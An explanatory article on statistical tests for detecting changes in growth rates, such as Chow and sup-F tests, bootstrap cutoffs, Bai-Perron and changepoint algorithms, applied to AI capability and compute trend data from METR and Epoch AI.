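# Structural-break tests and regime-switching models for detecting changed growth rates

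## What it means for a growth rate to change

Structural-break tests, regime-switching models and changepoint methods are statistical tools for deciding whether a series has begun to grow at a new rate or has only fluctuated around the old one. A structural-break test compares the fit of one trend line across the whole record with the fit of separate lines before and after some date. In a regime-switching model, the growth rate depends on a hidden state, such as slow or fast growth, which the analyst infers from the data. Changepoint methods search for the dates at which a series changes its behaviour, either in a finished record or as new observations arrive. Economists developed many of these methods for series such as productivity and national output. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, partly because a change in the slope of a trend might be the first sign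 that AI systems are speeding up AI research. However, the AI records are short and noisy.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, and then 16. On a linear chart, each step is larger than the one before, so the curve seems to take off wherever the chart ends, even though the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale, equal factors span equal distances, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

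The slope of a growth curve on a natural-log scale is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months gives a slope of 0.099 a month, or growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Four months gives 0.173, or a factor of 8 a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated doubling times close to both of these for its main capability measure, with 196 days over the whole record since 2019 and 131 days for models released since 2023 (METR, 2026).

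### The trend model

A straight line with one possible bend in it has the equation

y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity at time t, a is its starting level, b is the original growth rate, and τ is the break date. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the break and then equals the time elapsed since. Its coefficient d is the change in slope, so the growth rate is b before the break and b + d after it. With b at 0.099 and d at 0.074, the doubling time drops from seven months to four. The error term covers all other deviations from the line.

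The line bends at τ but does not jump. A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate, and it needs a different term, a constant that switches on at τ and stays on. Smooth curvature has no break date because the growth rate rises continuously, as it does when the equation contains a term in t².

In theory, these shapes are easy to tell apart. Suppose that a series has grown for a year at 0.10 log units a month, with a standard deviation of 0.20 around the trend line, and that the line is set to zero at month 0. The next three observations, two months apart, are 0.34, 0.56 and 0.90, all above the line. The table compares them with the predictions of four explanations and extends each prediction to two years.

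| Month | Observed | Old trend, lucky run | Level shift of 0.20 | Slope change to 0.15 | Smooth curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 12 | | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 24 | | 2.40 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 4.32 |

The curve in the last column has a growth rate of 0.12 at month 0, and that rate rises by 0.005 every month. Extended backwards, the curve stays within 0.12 of the old line for the whole preceding year, so the earlier record does not rule it out. The level shift, the slope change and the curve each miss the three new observations by at most 0.10, half the usual scatter. Chance variation around the old line fits less well but is still possible. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, three consecutive observations average 0.20 or more above the line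 about one time in 24.

Waiting longer helps distinguish only some of these explanations. By month 12, the slope change is 0.60 log units above the old trend, three times the scatter, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The slope change and the curve predict the same value at month 12 and diverge only afterwards. By month 24 they differ by 0.72 log units, a factor of about two in the original quantity. The level shift stays within 0.20 log units of the old trend, so detecting it requires averaging many observations.

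### Passing noise and permanent shocks

That interpretation of month 12 depends on the kind of error in the series. For example, a series might grow by 0.10 a month and have a single disturbance of 0.30 in the third month.

- Passing noise: a grading mistake inflates one model's score, and the next model's score is unaffected.
  The series runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.50.
- Permanent shock: a developer finds a better training method, and every later model keeps it.
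  The series runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80.

With passing noise, each observation equals the trend line plus its own error, so the series keeps returning to the line. If shocks are permanent, each observation equals the previous one plus the usual growth and a new error. This is called a random walk with drift, and it has no trend line to return to. One large permanent shock is a level shift, and several moderate ones in the same direction look very much like a change in the growth rate for as long as they last.

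The difference affects how often a method raises a false alarm and how long it takes to confirm a real change. If the scatter of 0.20 in the table came from permanent shocks, one with each observation, their combined effect would grow with the square root of the number of observations. Its typical size would be 0.49 after six observations (month 12) and 0.69 after twelve (month 24). The gap of 0.60 at month 12, which looked decisive before, would then be only slightly larger than a typical chance deviation. Keeping the old threshold would therefore lead an analyst to report breaks that never happened, while raising it would delay the detection of real ones.

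Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of error technological series contain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that studies of falling technology costs had typically fitted a trend line with temporary noise, and argued that a random walk with drift is a better choice. In their model, forecast errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, even when the analyst knows the average growth rate perfectly.

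AI series probably contain both kinds. Many of them are also frontier series, which record the best score reached by any model up to each date and so never fall. If measurement error inflates a record-setting model's score, that score stands until a later model beats it, so a temporary error behaves like a permanent one for a while. If error instead pushes a score below the current record, that score never enters the series.

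### False alarms, power and delay

Three quantities describe how well a method works. The false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a break when there was none. Power is the probability that it reports a break that did occur. Detection delay is the time between a break and its detection.

The example above gives numbers for all of them, assuming that the noise is temporary, independent and normal and that the analyst knows the old trend. A simple rule is to report a change when the three latest observations average at least 0.20 above that trend. At month 6, this rule has a false alarm rate of about 4%, and its power is 50% if the growth rate really did rise to 0.15 at month 0. Raising the threshold to 0.30 cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.5%, but it also cuts the power to 19%. The stricter rule detects the change 96% of the time when applied to the observations from months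 8, 10 and 12, but that is half a year later.

A negative result is hard to interpret when the test has low power. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looked for a speed-up in four measures and found none in WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. But it noted that it had little power to detect a break, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. WeirdML scores may have grown steadily throughout, or their growth may have sped up without leaving enough evidence to detect.

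All these figures apply to a single test on a complete record. An analyst who is monitoring a series repeats the test every time new data arrive and stops at the first alarm, so each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. The looser rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm in a single test, but if someone applies it to a fresh set of three observations every six months, a series that never changes will produce at least one false alarm within five years about 35% of the time.

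Someone who notices that recent points look high, and then runs a one-off test at the date where they began to look high, has in effect been monitoring the data by eye, so it is a mistake to treat the test as a one-off.

### Three series about AI

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The slope of its logarithm over time measures how fast training runs grow. A frontier version of the series gains a point only when someone trains a model with more compute than any before it, so it fills in more slowly than the list of new models. The main difficulty is missing data. When Epoch AI launched its capability index, it said that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, which are not released for download, and especially for recent ones. The series is therefore least certain at its end, where a new break would appear.

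The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and models the expected result as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. It estimates all these parameters together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. There is no need to take the logarithm of an ECI score, because equal steps on the index already correspond to equal steps in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. The index's growth rate is therefore expressed in points per year and has no doubling time.

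Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, about seven a year, and reports a trend of 14 points a year over that period. The scores are noisy because models take different sets of benchmarks and a benchmark far too easy or too hard for a model provides almost no information about it. For GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, the 90% interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a width equal to about five months of growth at the current trend.

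METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's January 2026 revision used 11 record-setting models released since 2023, about four a year.

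The noise has several sources, which affect the trend differently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. If such values are all too long or too short by the same factor, every horizon moves together, which changes the level a in the trend model but not the slope b. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found this pattern in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error in human times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times stayed within 10% in every variation of the analysis.

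Errors that differ between early and late models are worse, because they change the slope of the fitted line. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though both calculations used largely the same models.

The most recent data points are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans more than a year of growth.

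Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks far more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a steady pace would therefore move through that range quickly and then seem to slow down.

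With so few points and so much noise, the ambiguity in the table above occurs in practice. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's tasks, four shapes of growth fit the data equally well, including a straight line and a quadratic curve, but their forecasts differ by years. Time horizons are forecast to reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 under the straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 under the quadratic.

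**Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when developers find better methods. Nobody observes it directly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ECI, combined capability scores with training compute figures to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. It concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which means efficiency grows by 0.149 log units a month and doubles every 4.6 months. A model can contribute to such an estimate only if it has both a capability score and a compute figure, which again reduces the amount of recent data. Errors in either figure also affect the estimate. If outsiders underestimate the compute used to train the latest models, efficiency growth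 will seem to have sped up.

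## Testing for breaks at known and unknown dates

Averaging three new observations, as in the earlier example, works only if the analyst already knows the old trend. Usually the analyst has to estimate it from the same short record that may contain the break. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gave economists their standard test for this situation, which covers any number of new observations. With one, the test checks whether the new point falls inside the prediction interval of the old line. With more, the analyst can fit a second line and compare it with the first.

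### A date fixed in advance

The comparison uses the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the observations and a fitted line. The analyst fits one line to the whole record and notes its RSS, then fits separate lines before and after the suspected date and adds their two RSS values together. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce. The test statistic is

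F = [(RSS one − RSS two)/q] / [RSS two/(n − k)]

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of coefficients in the model with a break, and q is the number of those coefficients that the break adds. The numerator is the improvement in fit per added coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. If there was no break, both estimate the same variance, so F tends to be near 1.

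For example, take ten quarterly observations of a series on a log scale:

0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5

Suppose someone suggested in advance that growth would change after the fifth quarter. Fitting one line to all the data leaves an RSS of 0.1429. Fitting separate lines before and after the break gives slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 a quarter, with RSS of 0.036 and 0.019, a total of 0.055. Each line has a level and a slope, so k is 4 and q is 2, and F = (0.0879/2)/(0.055/6) = 4.8. This is below the 5% cutoff of 5.14 for these values of q and n − k, so the test does not reject the hypothesis of no break, even though the estimated growth rate more than doubled.

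A line with a bend at the fifth observation gives a different answer. Its two halves have to meet, so it adds only one coefficient, the change in slope. Its RSS is 0.0551, almost the same as for two separate lines, so F = 0.0879/(0.0551/7) = 11.2. The cutoff is now 5.59, and the p-value, the probability of an F at least this large if there were no break, is 0.012. The first version used an extra coefficient to estimate a jump in level, which these data hardly contain. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review of the econometric methods, that valid restrictions produce more powerful tests. Invalid restrictions are harmful, though. If the series really did jump, a joined line would turn part of the jump into a change in slope.

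Both cutoffs assume that the errors are independent, have the same variance before and after the date and, in such a short record, are normally distributed. They also assume that growth on each side follows a straight line, because two lines also fit a smooth curve better than one does. When the variance may have changed, Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends the Wald statistic, which is closely related to F but can use a separate noise estimate for each side.

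The most easily violated assumption of a known-date test is that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An outside event can supply the date, but only if the analyst would have tested that event whatever the series looked like. For example, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is an obvious candidate for a break in ECI scores. An analyst who picked it from a list of ten notable releases because the scores bend there has searched the data for a break date.

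### What it costs to search for the date

Casini and Perron trace the usual remedy to Richard Quandt, who suggested in 1960 that analysts calculate the test statistic at every candidate date and take the largest value. The largest F statistic is called the sup-F statistic. The table shows this calculation for the ten observations above, with a joined bend at each date from the third observation to the eighth.

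| Bend at observation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.116 |
| F | 4.6 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The date with the largest F also has the smallest RSS, so the same search tests for a break and estimates when it happened. Three of the six F values exceed 5.59, the cutoff for a single date, but that cutoff is too low for this search because testing six dates makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. If the errors are independent and normal, a geometric bound on the maximum puts the 5% cutoff for the search at 10.8 or a little lower. The p-value for the largest F, 11.2, rises from 0.012 to as much as 0.047, so the break is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly.

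Donald Andrews derived the large-sample distribution of the maximum in 1993. The simplest case is a search for a jump in the mean of a series that does not grow, which involves one coefficient. At any single date, F is the square of a variable z that is approximately standard normal when there is no break, so it exceeds 3.84 with a probability of 5%. The values of z at two dates are correlated because both splits use the same data. For dates at fractions r and s of the way through the record, with r the earlier, the correlation is

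√[r(1 − s) / (s(1 − r))]

If there is no break, the t-statistics for a break at two candidate dates have a correlation of about 0.82 when the dates are 45% and 55% of the way through the sample, but only 0.18 when they are 15% and 85% of the way through. Searching the whole range is therefore like running several independent tests, though far fewer than the number of dates, so the critical value has to be higher than for a single known date. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009) calculated the critical values in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*.

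| Dates searched | 5% cutoff, one coefficient | 5% cutoff, two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 50% of the record | 8.04 | 10.96 |
| Middle 70% | 8.86 | 11.87 |
| Middle 90% | 9.90 | 13.01 |

With two coefficients, the cutoff applies to twice the F statistic. Published tables differ slightly. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives 8.68 where the table above has 8.86, because Andrews simulated the process on a grid of points, which can miss its highest peaks. *Approximate Asymptotic P-Values for Structural Change Tests* (Hansen 1995) provides formulas that convert a sup-F statistic into a p-value, so analysts no longer depend on a few tabulated cutoffs.

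If an analyst searches the middle 70% of a record for a jump in the mean but still uses the cutoff of 3.84, the false alarm rate is about 43% in a very long record, calculated from Andrews's limiting process. It is roughly a third in a record of 50 to 100 observations, which has fewer dates to try.

Leaving out candidate dates near the two ends is called trimming. At those dates, one of the two fits uses only a few observations, so a single unusual one can produce a very large F. Without trimming, the maximum F tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, so no fixed cutoff would work. Economists usually trim between 5% and 25% at each end, and *Shrinkage Estimation of Regression Models with Multiple Structural Changes* warns that different choices can lead to different conclusions. For example, a sup-F of 8.5 is significant with 25% trimming but not with 15%. An analyst should therefore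 choose the trimming before seeing the result.

Trimming also rules out the latest dates, where a new acceleration would be. Hansen describes a test that Andrews designed for this case. It measures how badly the last few observations fit the model and compares that with the misfit of every earlier stretch of the same length. The earlier stretches show how large a misfit is typical, and the errors need not follow a normal distribution. Hansen applied the test to the last three years of a quarterly US output series ending in 2011 and concluded that the relationship had not become unstable. A record with only a dozen observations would have too few earlier stretches for this comparison.

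### Cutoffs for trending series

Andrews's cutoffs assume that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that they fluctuate in the same way throughout the record. In a growth model, the explanatory variable is time, which always increases. This changes the correlations between F statistics at different dates, and therefore the distribution of their maximum.

The cutoff is lower for a joined bend than for a jump. Moving a candidate jump date past an observation switches that observation from one mean to the other, which can change F abruptly. The fitted line hardly changes when a bend moves by the same amount, so neighbouring dates give very similar results and the search amounts to fewer separate attempts. With evenly spaced data, independent normal errors, a long record and 15% trimming, the same geometric bound gives a 5% cutoff of at most 6.4. Using 3.84 after a search for a bend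 produces a false alarm at most 19% of the time, less than half the rate for a jump. Using 8.86, the cutoff for a jump, reduces the false alarm rate for a bend to about 1.4%, but the test will miss many real slope changes.

These figures apply to large samples, and AI records are small. Although the search above covered a narrower range of dates, it needed a cutoff close to 10.8 because its ten observations left only seven degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Using 6.4 for that search would give a false alarm up to one time in eight.

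It is usually simpler to calculate a cutoff for the series at hand by simulation. A bootstrap under the no-break model works as follows:

1. Fit a single line to the real series and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn errors, based on those residuals, to the fitted line. Give it the same observation dates as the real series.
3. Run the complete search on the artificial series, with the same trimming and the same type of break, and record its sup-F.
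4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F is at least as large as the real one.

Every simulated series goes through the same search for a break date, so the p-value already accounts for that search. The method needs no new theory to handle unevenly spaced data, a trend whose segments meet at the break, or a small sample.

The correction can reverse a test's conclusion. Hansen tested a model of quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011 for a change in any of seven coefficients and obtained a maximum Wald statistic of 27. The p-value was 0.008 using Andrews's table, but 0.106 using a bootstrap that held the explanatory variables fixed and scaled each date's simulated error by that date's residual. Hansen concluded that the standard test reports far too many breaks in small samples. His sample had about 200 observations, many times more than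 METR's series of record-setting models.

O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cutoffs perform poorly when explanatory variables change slowly or when the variance of the errors differs between observations. A "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its own date and multiplies it by a random number, did well in their simulations. This method would suit capability scores, since some models' scores have far wider error intervals than others.

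However, a bootstrap cutoff is reliable only if the bootstrap models the noise correctly. If the simulated series contain temporary shocks and the real one contains permanent shocks, the cutoff will be much too low. Econometricians have therefore developed tests that remain valid whether shocks are temporary or permanent.

### More than one break

A record may contain several breaks, and each additional one multiplies the possible combinations of dates. There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in 100 observations and about 71.5 million ways to place five. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the theory for this problem in 1998. Then Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, showed how to find the best combination without trying them all. Their method is dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions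 of smaller ones:

1. Fit a line to every stretch of consecutive observations and store its RSS. A record of 100 observations contains 5,050 such stretches.
2. For each date t, find the best single break in the record up to t. To do so, add the RSS of the stretch up to s to the RSS of the stretch from s + 1 to t, for every possible s, and keep the smallest total.
3. For each t, find the best pair of breaks. The last break is at some date s, so add the stored one-break result for the record up to s to the RSS of the stretch from s + 1 to t, and again keep the smallest total.
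4. Continue until the desired number of breaks, then trace the stored dates back from the end of the record.

The method works because the best arrangement of breaks before s does not depend on anything after s. The number of lines to fit grows with the square of the number of observations, regardless of the number of breaks.

The analyst must also set a minimum segment length, which serves the same purpose as trimming. Economists often use 15% of the record, which allows up to five breaks. But 15% of METR's 11 record-setting models since 2023 is fewer than two observations, and a line fits any two points exactly. Requiring at least four models in each segment allows only one break.

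RSS cannot determine the number of breaks, because it keeps falling as the analyst adds more. One solution is a sequence of tests. Starting from a model with some number of breaks, the analyst searches each of its segments for one more, compares the best improvement with a cutoff that accounts for all these searches, and stops when no addition is significant. The alternative is an information criterion, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

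BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises with the number of estimated quantities, p, and the analyst selects the model with the lowest total. In the ten-observation example with the date fixed in advance, replacing one line with two lowers the first term by 9.5 and raises the second by 4.6. BIC therefore selects two lines, although Chow's test on the same two models did not detect a break. In a short record, BIC can set a lower threshold for a break than a 5% test does.

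Researchers disagree about whether sequential tests or information criteria are better for estimating the number of breaks. *Change-Point Detection in Time Series* (2024) summarises the argument that, even with unlimited data, sequential tests find too many breaks with a probability equal to their significance level, whereas information criteria converge on the right number. Casini and Perron favour the tests, citing simulations in which the tests estimated the number more accurately. Data series about AI are short, so simulations of finite records are more relevant to them than a guarantee about unlimited data, though the simulations covered other kinds of series.

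Sequential tests can also stop too early. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, no single break fits well, so a test of one break against none may detect nothing, which ends the search. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, typically five. If this test detects a change, the sequential tests can start from one break instead of none.

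### How precisely the data can date a break

The date of a break can be quite uncertain even when the evidence that it happened is strong. In the ten-observation example, the estimated date is the fifth observation, but comparing the RSS values in the table gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from the third observation to the seventh. This interval excludes only one of the six candidate dates.

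For a jump in the mean with independent errors, Bai's standard formula gives a 95% interval that extends 11(σ/δ)² observations to either side of the estimated break date, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the size of the jump. A jump of two standard deviations gives about three observations on either side, and a jump of half a standard deviation gives 44. Only observations near the break help to date it, so the formula does not include the length of the record, and ten more years of data after a jump would do little to narrow the interval.

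Dating a joined bend is different because observations far from the bend help to fix the two lines, and therefore the point where they meet. With n₁ evenly spaced observations before the bend and n₂ after it, the standard error of the date is approximately (2σ/d)·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where d is the change in slope. In the earlier example, where the slope changes from 0.10 to 0.15, 12 monthly observations on each side give a standard error of 3.3 months and a 95% interval that extends more than six months in each direction.

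These formulas can make a date look more certain than it is. Casini and Perron report that Bai's intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small. An alternative by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller has more accurate coverage but produces much wider intervals, sometimes as wide as the whole record. Hansen calculated both for US output. He estimated that the possible break in the growth equation came at the end of 1980, and Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. The Elliott–Müller interval ran from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, covering most of the record but excluding the estimate itself. The RSS was nearly flat around its minimum, which Hansen read as a sign of a weak break or none at all. For a fall in the volatility of output, the RSS had a sharp minimum in 1983. Bai's interval for that break was only two quarters wide, but the Elliott–Müller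 interval ran from 1980 to 1993.

### Changepoint algorithms

The Bai–Perron method fits separate lines that need not meet. According to the software manual of Estima, which publishes an econometrics package, it cannot handle a trend that changes slope without changing level. Statisticians have developed methods for that case in the literature on changepoint detection, where records often contain thousands of observations. Many of these methods minimise a penalised cost:

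RSS/σ² + β × (number of changes)

An extra change is worth including only if it lowers RSS/σ² by more than the penalty β. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) gives 2·ln(n) as perhaps the most common choice of β. This is the BIC penalty for two quantities, the new slope and its date.

When the noise level is known and the choice is between one bend and none, this is the same as the sup-F test with β as the cutoff. The geometric bound therefore also applies to its false alarm rate. With a search over the middle 70% of the record, the penalty of 2·ln(n) gives a false alarm at most about 6% of the time with 20 observations and 1.2% with 100. A larger β reduces false alarms further but also lowers power.

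In practice the analyst has to estimate σ, and an error in the estimate changes the effective penalty. If the estimate is 30% too low, RSS/σ² doubles, which has the same effect as halving β. The false alarm rate with 100 observations could then be as high as 13%.

The simplest way to search for several breaks is binary segmentation, which finds the best single change, splits the record there, and repeats the search in each part. It is fast and works well for jumps in the mean, but it can fail for changes in slope. If a growth rate rises in two equal steps, one third and two thirds of the way through a record without noise, a single bend at either true date explains 84% of the series' deviation from a straight line. A bend halfway between them, where the growth rate did not change, explains 93%, so binary segmentation chooses the halfway point and keeps it in all later steps. For two equal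 jumps in the mean at the same dates, a change at a true date explains 75% and one at the midpoint only 67%. Casini and Perron cite a proof by Yang that finding breaks one at a time, which is reliable in many other models, fails for linear trends.

Narrowest-over-threshold, by Baranowski and colleagues, improves on binary segmentation. It fits a single bend within each of many randomly chosen stretches of the record and keeps the stretches where the bend improves the fit by more than a threshold. It then selects the narrowest of these, which is the least likely to contain two changes, and repeats the search on either side of its bend. The threshold has the same role as the penalty β.

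PELT ("pruned exact linear time") finds the exact minimum of the penalised cost by dynamic programming. It saves time by permanently discarding any date that can no longer be the most recent change in the best solution. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) calls it highly effective for changes in the mean but notes that many real processes change slope instead. The version for means fits a staircase to a steadily growing series and reports a change at every step, although the growth rate never changed. Maidstone and colleagues show this with measurements of a rotating bacterium, where a model of constant levels split each period of steady rotation into several short periods of rest.

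Taking differences between successive observations turns a slope change into a jump in the mean, which PELT can detect. This approach suits data with permanent shocks. When the noise is temporary, each error appears in two successive differences with opposite signs, so a method that treats the differences as independent loses much of the evidence for a slope change.

PELT also can't simply fit joined lines instead of constant levels. Its shortcut, like Bai and Perron's, requires the best solution before a change to be independent of the data after it, but the height at which two lines meet affects the fit on both sides. Maidstone and colleagues solved this with the CPOP algorithm. For each date t, it stores a function f(φ), the lowest penalized error from fitting the record up to t with joined lines that end at height φ. To extend the record, it tries each possible date and height for the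 most recent bend, and adds the stored error up to that point, the error of a straight line from there to the new end, and the penalty. For any fixed set of bends, the penalized error is a quadratic function of φ, so three numbers describe it. CPOP keeps the calculation manageable by keeping only the sets of bends that give the lowest penalized error at some height. It can process 10,000 observations with 100 changes in a few minutes.

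In the same paper's simulations, narrowest-over-threshold located changes well but estimated the trend less accurately than CPOP. Trend filtering, which penalises the total size of the slope changes instead of their number, estimated the trend well but never located the changes accurately.

AI series are short enough for a computer to try every combination of one or two bends directly, so the speed of these algorithms hardly matters. The CPOP software's other features are more useful. Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, extended it to handle unevenly spaced observations, errors whose variance changes across observations, and bends at dates between observations. All three matter because models are released at irregular intervals and their scores differ in precision. The software can also find the best solution for every penalty within a range, so an analyst can check whether a slightly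 higher penalty removes a reported bend.

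## How tests report breaks that did not happen

A test keeps its false alarm rate at 5% only if the noise has the properties used to derive the cutoff and a series without a break grows at a constant rate. Both assumptions often fail. Shocks may be permanent or fade slowly, and growth may speed up gradually. The analyst can then find breaks that never happened, even if the calculations are correct and the sup-F cutoff allows for the search over break dates.

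### Permanent shocks

A random walk with constant drift has a single growth rate, but its chart nearly always seems to bend. The line that best fits the whole series is far from the data for long stretches, and a second line fits those stretches better.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to a long random walk, then lets the line bend once, without a jump, a fraction r of the way through. On average, the bend removes a share 1.5·r(1 − r) of the squared deviations from the line, or 37.5% at the midpoint. If the deviations were noise that does not persist, the bend would remove about 1% in a record of 100 observations. The F statistic is roughly the ratio of the share removed to the share left, multiplied by the number of observations. In a random walk neither share depends on the length of the record, so F keeps rising as data accumulate. At the usual 5% cutoff, a test for a bend fixed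 in advance at the midpoint gives a false alarm in slightly more than half of random walks with 20 observations and in about 80% of those with 100. Searching for the date of the bend raises the false-alarm rate further.

False breaks tend to appear halfway through the record because the share r(1 − r) is largest there. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) found that the usual estimate of a break date is reliable in long records if shocks fade, but that permanent shocks can lead an analyst to find a break near the middle of a series that has none. *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this mathematically. Information criteria do not prevent false breaks. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that BIC selects far too many breaks when the series is a random walk without any.

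An analyst who knows that the shocks are permanent can test the differences between successive observations for a jump in the mean. This returns the false alarm rate to normal but requires far more data. In the earlier example, observations came two months apart, the scatter was 0.20, and growth rose from 0.10 to 0.15 a month. With temporary noise and a known break date, a 5% test has 80% power once there are about nine observations on each side of the break. If each observation instead adds a permanent shock with a typical size of 0.20, the same power requires 63 observations on each side, which means more than ten years of data after the break.

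### When an ignored break looks like permanent shocks

So the analyst needs to know which kind of noise the series contains. The standard check is a test for a unit root, the property that makes shocks permanent. In the common version, developed by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, the analyst regresses each change in the series on the level just before it and a trend. If shocks fade, a series above its trend line tends to fall back, so the coefficient on the level is negative. In a random walk, the coefficient is zero.

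Pierre Perron pointed out in 1989 that ignoring a break makes this check unreliable. In 40 observations from the same example, with passing noise and the slope change halfway through, the series lies above a single fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. Neighbouring deviations from that line have a correlation of about 0.6, although the errors are independent, and the correlation approaches 1 as the record grows. A stable trend with one bend can therefore look like a random walk.

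Perron reexamined a set of long US economic series that earlier researchers had mostly classed as random walks. He allowed for a break at the crash of 1929 or the oil price shock of 1973, and could then reject the random walk for most of the series. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that he had chosen these dates knowing how the data had behaved. They searched the data for the break date and used cutoffs that accounted for the search. They found weaker evidence than Perron had against a random walk for many of the series, but stronger evidence against it for several.

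Their method assumes that a random walk has no break, so it doesn't allow for a random walk whose drift changed. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2012) explain in *On Infimum Dickey-Fuller Unit Root Tests Allowing for a Trend Break Under The Null* that if the series is one of these, the test will wrongly reject the random walk with a probability that approaches one as the record gets longer. The problem is circular, because testing for a break requires knowledge of the noise, which can't be identified without knowledge of the break.

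### Testing a slope change without knowing the noise

Two tests published in 2009 avoid the circle. The one in *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) adapts to the persistence of the noise. For a given break date it works roughly as follows:

1. Fit the trend with its break and estimate α, the share of each deviation that survives to the next observation. It is 0 for independent passing noise and 1 for permanent shocks.
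2. Correct the estimate upwards, because short records tend to produce values that are too low. If the result is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract α times the previous observation from each observation, do the same to the trend terms, and test the change in slope on the transformed data.

The procedure is the ordinary test on levels when α is 0 and the test on differences when α is 1. When the break date is unknown, it takes an exponentially weighted average of the statistics at all candidate dates, whereas sup-F takes the maximum. Perron and Yabu report that its false alarm rate is nearly the same under temporary and permanent shocks, and that in many cases its power is close to that of a test that uses the true α.

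Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, run both tests and average them:

t = λ·t(levels) + (1 − λ)·t(differences)

The weight λ comes from separate tests of whether the series returns to a trend. It is close to 1 if shocks seem temporary and close to 0 if they seem permanent. If the break date is unknown, the analyst finds the largest statistic in levels and the largest in differences, and takes their weighted average.

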